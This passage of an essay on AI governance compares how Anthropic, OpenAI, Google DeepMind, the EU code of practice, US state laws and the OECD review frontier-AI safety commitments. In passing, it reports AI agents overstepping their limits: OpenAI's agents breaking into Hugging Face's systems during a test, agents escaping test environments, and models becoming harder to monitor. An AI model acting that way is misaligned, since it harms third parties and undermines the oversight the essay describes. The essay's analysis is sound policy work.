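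The August report was less clear about automated R&D. The policy's threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if an ordinary year multiplies the company's effective computing power by 9, for instance, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

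Anthropic reported in August that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. With that factor, growth in the example above would be about 76 times instead of 81. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had since crossed it.

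Because the result was so close, the wording of the threshold matters a great deal. Anthropic had revised it on 8 July, again one week before the coverage date, to clarify that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, keeping overall progress level. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. The new definition may well be better, but it also makes the threshold harder to meet.

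METR could not publish all the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also has some financial independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

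Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". The forecasts are largely unpublished.

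It is unclear whether this determination makes the next external review mandatory, because the rule applies to reports that cover a highly capable model. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The company has therefore met the threshold, possibly without any individual model having done so. If the next Risk Report is heavily redacted, Anthropic could treat an outside review of it as optional. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets such clauses. Anthropic has voluntarily brought in METR twice, so it may well do so again.

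### Three days late in 2024

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving them, but does not need its agreement. Anthropic must log the differences between versions. It must also publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not see a change before then.

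The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to repeat its evaluations every three months. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. Anthropic said on its policy page that the delay had let its teams draw out the models' abilities more fully, which improved the results. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, although a large enough increase in the scale of a model's training could still require evaluations sooner.

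The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it. In the new version's changelog, the company said the three-month schedule had pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly. If so, an implementation review had revealed a problem with the adequacy of the promise, and a longer interval was a reasonable correction. But missing a deadline by three days does not show that Anthropic needed the three extra months it gave itself, and nobody outside the company could compare a rushed set of tests with an unhurried one.

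The same review found three other shortfalls. Staff had replaced some of the tests named in the policy and left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one domain, they had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. It responded by tracking missing techniques systematically, and it changed or clarified the policy to address the late evaluations, the replaced tests and the safety margin.

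### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

The dispute over version 3.0 concerns a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to wait if the safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did.

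Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest safeguards are now mostly recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses that lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

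Suppose three companies are about to build highly capable models and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to stop if its own safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 and its successors allow it to go ahead. This is probably the situation in which a promise to pause would be hardest to keep, and the revision plainly weakened that promise here.

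Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. On this view, the old promise was a mistake because the risk to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic also pointed to measures meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable when it announced the new version. This revision introduced the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

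*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but adds that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. Even so, GovAI's initial reaction was "rather negative".

Zvi criticized Anthropic at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credited the company with announcing the change before it had to break the promise. But he argued that people had relied on the old commitment when making important decisions, and that breaking it would make future agreements harder, both among AI companies and between companies and governments. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

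Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that many people believed the company had committed to pausing even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this belief. He also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

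Neither side disputes that Anthropic gave up a promise, or that it had the formal power to do so. They disagree about how much a promise is worth when its author keeps the right to withdraw it. Karnofsky's reply describes the text fairly, but it also suggests that the public should never have relied on the pause commitment, which is close to Zvi's conclusion.

Anthropic was open about the main change, as the companies promised in Seoul, and explained it in the policy's introduction. Its records are less helpful on the details. The changelog describes version 3.0 only as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation. The policy page lists a marked-up comparison for each of the small revisions from 3.1 to 3.3 but not for version 3.0, where readers would need one most.

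The argument continued in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed version 3.0 of the policy among reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This counts against the prediction that a company without a binding promise would never stop. But the pause is narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as deployment. Anthropic also chose to pause and can choose when to resume, whereas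 version 2.2 of its policy tied that decision to the state of its safeguards.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised to review their frameworks yearly. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) provides for a review, at least once a year, of whether the framework is still sufficient, and an internal safety advisory group considers proposed changes. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) sets a similar interval, but its review also covers adherence to the framework, which OpenAI's yearly clause does not cover.

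Anthropic assesses models in Risk Reports every three to six months, but version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no date for reviewing the policy itself. Anthropic has still revised the policy often, issuing five versions in less than five months. A yearly review date would matter more at a company that preferred to leave an outdated framework in place.

Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's commitments depend on what its competitors do. Version 2 of its framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

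In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company would revise its rules in response. This was in substance an event-triggered review, and it began about a month after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. A yearly review could have started much later.

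OpenAI decided for itself what to rewrite, but it did not entirely control the trigger. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have treated it as a private matter. An incident confined to OpenAI's own systems might not have created the same pressure.

### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

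On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could examine a new model while the company was still deciding what to do with it. METR's reviews of the Risk Reports, by contrast, appeared more than two months after the reports.

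METR has shown that companies will accept fairly close examination. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents they use internally. Later that year, over about eleven weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers.

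McCandlish said on 5 November that this work had begun well before Anthropic's September pledge and was separate from it, though he called the work a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. It therefore doesn't fulfil the pledge. He also promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's compliance with its own policy.

The value of the pledges will depend on terms that version 3.4 does not contain, because Anthropic wrote that version two months before the pledges. If a company could veto evaluators' findings, as Anthropic could in METR's pilot review, they could work inside it every day and still be unable to tell the public anything. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models. Anthropic could add the evaluators' access and their right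 to publish in the same revision.

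## The EU code of practice and American state laws

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts review rules that it cannot change alone, unlike those in its own framework. It must also show a regulator some of the results of its reviews. California, New York and Illinois require reviews by law.

### A voluntary code attached to a binding law

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is currently presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague about how providers should do these things.

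According to Digital Policy Alert, thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU code of practice, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 1 August 2025.

No company has to sign the code, and Meta said in July 2025 that it would not. Companies that don't sign can demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways. Signatories get a simpler process, in which the European Commission concentrates on whether they adhere to the code. The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so CSET slightly overstates the benefit when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies with the Act. A signatory that withdrew would still have all its duties under the Act, so it would gain much less by leaving than a company that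 abandoned its Seoul pledge.

Each signatory to the code assesses its own framework at least every 12 months. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, reviews the code itself at least every two years.

### How a signatory reviews its framework

The rules for signatories are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company must have a finished framework at least two weeks before it releases a model with systemic risk, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. It then has to assess the framework every 12 months, counting from the release. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own adherence, or will do so. The code gives three examples of such grounds:

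- The company is going to change how it develops models, and the change could foreseeably make the risks from one of them unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss, involving one of its models or a similar one, suggests that the risks are not acceptable.
- The risks from a model have changed or are likely to change, for instance because a safeguard works less well or the model has gained new capabilities.

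An accident at one company can oblige its competitors to review their own frameworks, because "similar" models count. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, any signatory with comparable agents had good reason to ask whether its framework would have prevented such a break-in.

The company assesses whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. To judge adequacy, it examines whether its processes suit the risks from its models, given how it develops and uses them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. A framework that is adequate for a company's current chatbot may therefore be inadequate if the company plans to release an agent within that period. To judge adherence, the company lists every instance since the last assessment in which it did not follow the framework, with the reasons, and the measures it needs to keep to the framework. If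 it sees a risk of further lapses, it writes a plan to prevent them.

The company does all this itself. It must give the AI Office the unredacted framework, and every later update, within five business days of confirming the text. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why, which should make unannounced revisions of the kind Zhu found much harder. But the notification clause does not mention the assessment. A company that found several lapses and left its framework unchanged would have no update to send, and the AI Office would probably have to ask for the assessment.

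### Reports on individual models

A signatory also writes a Model Report for each model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It should give the report to the AI Office by the day the model goes on the EU market. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

The company has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. It may have given the model new tools, for example, or learned that its tests were badly inaccurate. The code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for this unless the company is deliberately changing a model, in which case it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change.

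For its most capable models on the market, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month, or if the model meets the code's criteria for being at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The AI Office must receive each updated report within five business days of its confirmation.

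### An incident in May and a new version in September

Suppose a company releases its most capable model in the EU on 11 January 2027. On 10 May it learns that the model, working as an agent for a customer, has broken into another firm's servers. On 20 September it releases a more capable version.

| Latest date | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2026 | Finish its framework |
| 11 January 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
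| 15 May 2027 | Send a first report on the break-in |
| 12 June 2027 | Send a further incident report if the case is unresolved, and then at least every four weeks |
| 11 July 2027 | Send a six-month update of the Model Report, unless an exception applies |
| Before release on 20 September 2027 | Complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report |
| 11 January 2028 | Assess the framework |

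The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cyberattack, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A final report, including an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

The incident may well require an updated Model Report too, since the code lists serious incidents among the grounds for an update. If the company sends that update in June, its next six-month deadline moves to December, and the work for the September release will come before then.

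The company also has to assess its framework in May if the break-in probably means that the risks are unacceptable, which is a matter of judgement. If the model got around a safeguard that the framework relies on, the company almost certainly has to do the assessment. If the customer had given the agent another firm's passwords by mistake, the company could reasonably decide that its framework was sound.

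The September release raises the same question even before it happens, because the code covers developments that "will" undermine a framework. A company that foresees a problem in August shouldn't wait for the release. The code does not specify whether an early assessment restarts the 12-month period, so a cautious company would do another by 11 January 2028 anyway.

### Two years or something faster

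The Commission has promised a review of the code at least every two years but has not said when the two years begin. If they run from the code's publication in July 2025 or the adequacy decision three weeks later, the first review is due in the summer of 2027. Article 56 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is less specific and has the AI Office encourage the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge.

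By 4 December 2026 there was no public sign that a formal revision had begun. The AI Office has instead been explaining the existing text. After its fourth taskforce meeting with signatories, in July 2026, it published its view that companies may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, as reported in Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. This interpretation could matter a great deal because Anthropic and OpenAI both leave room in their frameworks for arguments based on what competitors do. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a checklist for deciding who inside a company is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking its risks.

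A predictable two-year review cycle has advantages. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that the code's requirements for compliance and audit structures may conflict with what companies already have, and a company that has just reorganised would not want new requirements six months later. Wide consultation also takes time. The first version took a year, with more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions, and a quicker process would probably involve fewer people. Frequent revision is also less necessary because the code requires a framework to be at least "state-of-the-art", a standard that should rise as methods improve even if nobody edits the code.

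The argument for a faster route is that two years is a long time in AI. The code was one year old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the AI Office starts its review in the summer of 2027 and redrafting takes as long as the original drafting did, companies will still be following the 2025 text in mid-2028. The AI Office can fill some of the gap through interpretation, but it can't add a duty that is missing from both the code and the Act that way.

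The Commission has left room for both approaches. The AI Office may update the code in response to new technology, changed risks or experience with enforcement, and it may propose "a streamlined process" for doing so. A reasonable compromise would be to revise the main commitments every two years and the technical appendices, on subjects such as model evaluations and security, more often. Either way, the AI Office will need a way to tell whether the code is working. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* notes that the code has no formal performance indicators.

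The Commission's account includes no provision for the code to lapse if a review ends without agreement, so companies would presumably keep using the existing version.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

For the first year after the Act's duties for these models took effect, the AI Office promised not to penalise signatories that were still putting the code into practice. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The office can now demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

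The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but this must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies received requests. Some questions concerned copyright and training data. Providers of the most advanced models also had to explain their safety and security measures, including how they use outside experts to test models and how they monitor models after release.

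On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments over the summer. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

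Her last point reveals a weakness in the incident deadlines. The five-day period for reporting a cyberattack starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may report weeks after an attack and still be on time. The code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to track relevant information before any incident occurs.

The Commission's questions amount to an event-triggered review by an outside authority. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

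On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The legal outcome is hard to predict. The Act contains exemptions for research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

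Others want the AI Office to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. But four months is not long for a new regulator, and requests for information are the usual first step.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American laws apply to large developers directly, without a voluntary code in between.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main review duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They carry out the review themselves and don't have to publish a report on it. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new text and their reasons for the change. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary,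 normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

California also has a second review cycle, for the law itself. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". This is more frequent than the AI Office's review of the code but much narrower, and the legislature would still have to act on the advice.

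New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so it also requires developers to publish a framework and review it every year. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's 15 days for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish a report each year, giving New York a more specialised supervisor than California has.

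Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, while the other two laws do not require developers to hire an outside auditor. This is potentially the most important difference between the laws, because auditors can see internal evidence that readers of a published framework cannot, such as the survey answers METR checked at Anthropic. The White House Accord's signatories are due to hire auditors more than a year earlier, under a voluntary commitment.

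The EU and California also differ in who can read developers' safety documents. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and almost unredacted Model Reports, but the public may see little because, as CSET points out, signatories have to publish summaries only under limited conditions and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. European officials are therefore likely to know more about a company than Californian officials, but journalists will usually learn more from the documents California requires.

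### When the promise becomes enforceable

Companies find it harder to escape an inconvenient review when the law requires it. Anthropic could lengthen its own testing interval in 2024, but it cannot extend California's yearly review to two years. A company also risks a fine if it ignores or misleads the AI Office, whereas FedScoop's questions to the White House signatories went largely unanswered.

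The duty may also encourage companies to promise less. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer that promised to halt deployment if a model crossed a certain threshold, but deployed it anyway, has broken its framework and may have to pay. If it had promised only to "consider appropriate measures" at that threshold, it would probably owe nothing, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording.

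SaferAI found many such phrases in company frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create the problem. The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A company might reasonably risk the fine to make a clear promise that reassures its customers and staff.

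The EU code protects against vague promises better than California's SB 53 does. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how demanding to be. The code requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one their models have not yet reached (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories still choose which risks to accept, but they have to justify the choice to the AI Office.

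A company can also keep its legal promises and its more ambitious ones in separate documents. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating them may preserve promises that a company would never make under threat of a fine, but it leaves the most demanding promises without legal force.

Enforcement also depends on whether the authorities can check what companies tell them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a company that lists its lapses in a framework assessment could get into more trouble than one that leaves them out.

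## International reporting and dialogue on AI: the Hiroshima Process, the Council of Europe, the UN and the US–China talks

The main international scheme for checking AI companies' promises relies even more on the companies' own declarations than the EU code does. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, companies answer a questionnaire about their safety practices, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers. Governments have separate arrangements for their own AI commitments, through the Council of Europe, the United Nations and talks between the United States and China. These are newer and have so far produced less material for reviewers to assess.

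### The G7 code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. In October, G7 leaders agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which offers "voluntary guidance" to developers. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline and summary by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists eleven actions in the code. They include identifying risks, watching for weaknesses after release, reporting publicly, securing systems, marking AI-generated content and researching safety.

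The code is broad. Its first action is to take appropriate measures to identify, evaluate and reduce risks, and almost any serious company could claim to do that. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD for ways to monitor how organisations that adopt the code apply it. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a reporting framework that summer, and the OECD opened it to everyone on 7 February 2025.

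Participating organisations report on how they handle risk, transparency, governance, content authentication and safety research, and on what they do to advance global interests. The OECD publishes the reports online, where anyone can compare them. It lists participants under a Hiroshima Process brand but emphasises that a listing is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

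The reports can support an implementation review because each company compares its practices with the code. There is less provision for an adequacy review of the code itself. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications promises in *Documents of Achievement* that the G7 documents will be "reviewed and updated as necessary" as technology develops, but gives no interval. CAIDP's timeline, which runs to March 2026, records no revision of the code.

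### From a deadline to a standing invitation

Organisations had until 15 April 2025 to submit a report for the first round, and the OECD published the results a week later. CAIDP counts 17 organisations in this round, but the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists 19, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since then, organisations have been free to report at any time, and the OECD encourages them to update their reports every year.

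| Date | Participation |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | 19 organisations have published reports |
| September 2025 | 20 organisations are covered by the OECD's analysis |
| 4 May 2026 | 25 organisations have published reports |
| 28 May 2026 | More than 50 organisations have pledged to report under version 2.0 |

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page suggests that the 2025 analysis covered all 25 reports, but the analysis's abstract mentions 20 organisations. The other five probably reported too late to be included. Only six organisations joined in the year after the first group, which is slow growth for a scheme backed by seven governments.

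The OECD's announcements count reports and pledges but not updates, so they also don't show how many of the first reporters reported again. An organisation that reported in April 2025 and never again would still be one of the 25. For a review cycle, the number of updates matters more than the total, because a company's second report could show whether it had done what it planned in the first and what had changed as its models improved.

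Rolling submission lets a company report when its staff have time, or soon after it releases an important model, and newcomers don't have to wait a year for the next round. The disadvantage is that companies are invited to update their reports but have no deadline, so a company can go eighteen months without an update and not be late.

The OECD has partly solved this problem with a cut-off. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will feed into its next collective analysis. A company that missed the date can still publish a report, but the analysis won't include it, which may be enough to make some companies hurry. The OECD didn't give a date for the analysis when it announced the cut-off. The first analysis took about five months from the April deadline, so a similar pace would put the second in early 2027.

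### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new questionnaire is simpler and more structured. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that only use them, so that each answers the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents. Organisations can link their answers to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

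The added structure was a sensible response to the first round. Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the first submissions varied widely, partly because the reporting tool was so unstructured. More specific questions should make it easier to see when a company has avoided one, but readers will find it harder to compare a company's 2026 answers with its answers to the old questions.

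Version 2.0 is also meant to attract many more small and medium-sized businesses. This may spread good habits, but it makes the number of participants a poor guide to how well the scheme covers the most dangerous models. For example, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Cohere and Fayston Preparatory School have all pledged to use the new version, and each counts equally towards the total.

Google and Anthropic both reported in 2025 but are not on the list of pledges, since companies can report without making a pledge first. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments (Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI) are neither on that list nor among the first 19 reporters.

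A company can also pledge to report and then miss the round. CADE named Amazon among the companies that had promised to take part in the first cycle, but Amazon was not one of the 19 organisations whose reports appeared that April. A year later it was on the list of pledges for version 2.0. Such a delay does little harm, and Amazon may have had a good reason. But the scheme does not require a company to explain why it missed a round, and readers have to compare the list of pledges with the list of published reports to notice.

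### What the OECD learned from the first reports

The OECD describes *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its 2025 analysis of the first round, as "preliminary insights". According to an OECD press release (2025), many of the organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (red-teaming) and AI tools for understanding how models behave. The organisations varied both in the risks that worried them and in how they identified risks. Hersey noticed that companies often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, which suggests that some practices in these voluntary reports exist because of binding law.

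Participants also told the OECD that reporting had helped them internally. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Reporting Framework*, cites benefits for coordination and building expertise. This is plausible, because to answer a question about incident response, someone has to find out which department handles it, and may discover that two departments each thought the other was responsible. A company can benefit from that discovery even if no outsider reads its report. However, the evidence is self-reported by organisations that chose to take part.

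The reports are weak evidence of the "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency" that the OECD saw in them, because they came from only twenty organisations, several of which already published a good deal about safety.

The more serious limitation is that the OECD relied on what the companies wrote. Suppose two companies both report that they test whether their models can help with cyberattacks. One had a single engineer spend two afternoons on it, and the other hired an outside laboratory for two months. Readers can tell the difference only if the companies chose to describe their tests in detail. Analysts who read 20 such reports can count the organisations that claim to run adversarial tests, but to find out how many run good ones, they would need the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

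Participants in the Hiroshima Process could strengthen the framework by questioning one another about their reports, as governments do about their trade policies at the World Trade Organization. The OECD would not need any power to inspect companies. The Hiroshima Process Friends Group is well suited to this and met in Tokyo in February 2025 and again in March 2026. CAIDP counts 66 countries and regions in the group and 38 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in its Partners' Community. If the Friends Group spent one day a year questioning five companies about their latest reports, those companies would have a reason to keep the reports current and to avoid answers they could not defend.

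In a statement before the 2025 G7 summit, CAIDP asked the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. It welcomed the company reports but argued that voluntary commitments could not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights.

### The Council of Europe's convention

CAIDP recommended, among other things, that G7 leaders ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Because it is a treaty, the parties that report under it are mostly governments.

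Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention promise to keep the use of AI by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address risks from AI use by other private companies, but each party can choose to apply the convention's obligations to those companies directly or take other measures. The convention does not cover national defence.

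Each party has to report to a Conference of the Parties on what it has done to meet these obligations, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The conference sets the format and process for the reports. It also discusses how to interpret the convention, considers possible amendments, and can hold public hearings. So the same body can do both implementation review and adequacy review.

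The convention sets a deadline for the first report but no interval for later ones. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the conference when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers requests it. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. An amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, so any one party can block it.

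A government that has only signed the convention is not bound by any of this. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In June 2025, nine months after the first signatures, CAIDP was still urging the G7 countries to ratify. The reviews will come even later, because a country that became a party on 1 January 2027 would have until the end of 2028 to submit its first report. By then, its officials would probably be using very different AI systems from those in use when it ratified.

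The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification looks unlikely while President Trump is in office. He has since said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Its main task is to write a yearly report that summarises research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report is supposed to be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies.

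At the Global Dialogue, governments and other participants discuss the panel's report and their experience of governing AI. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs of each meeting write a summary of the discussion. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

This cycle produces a report and a meeting every year, but no government or company has made a specific promise for it to review. For example, the panel can describe how quickly AI agents are getting better at hacking, but it has no mandate to say whether a particular country has done enough about these agents.

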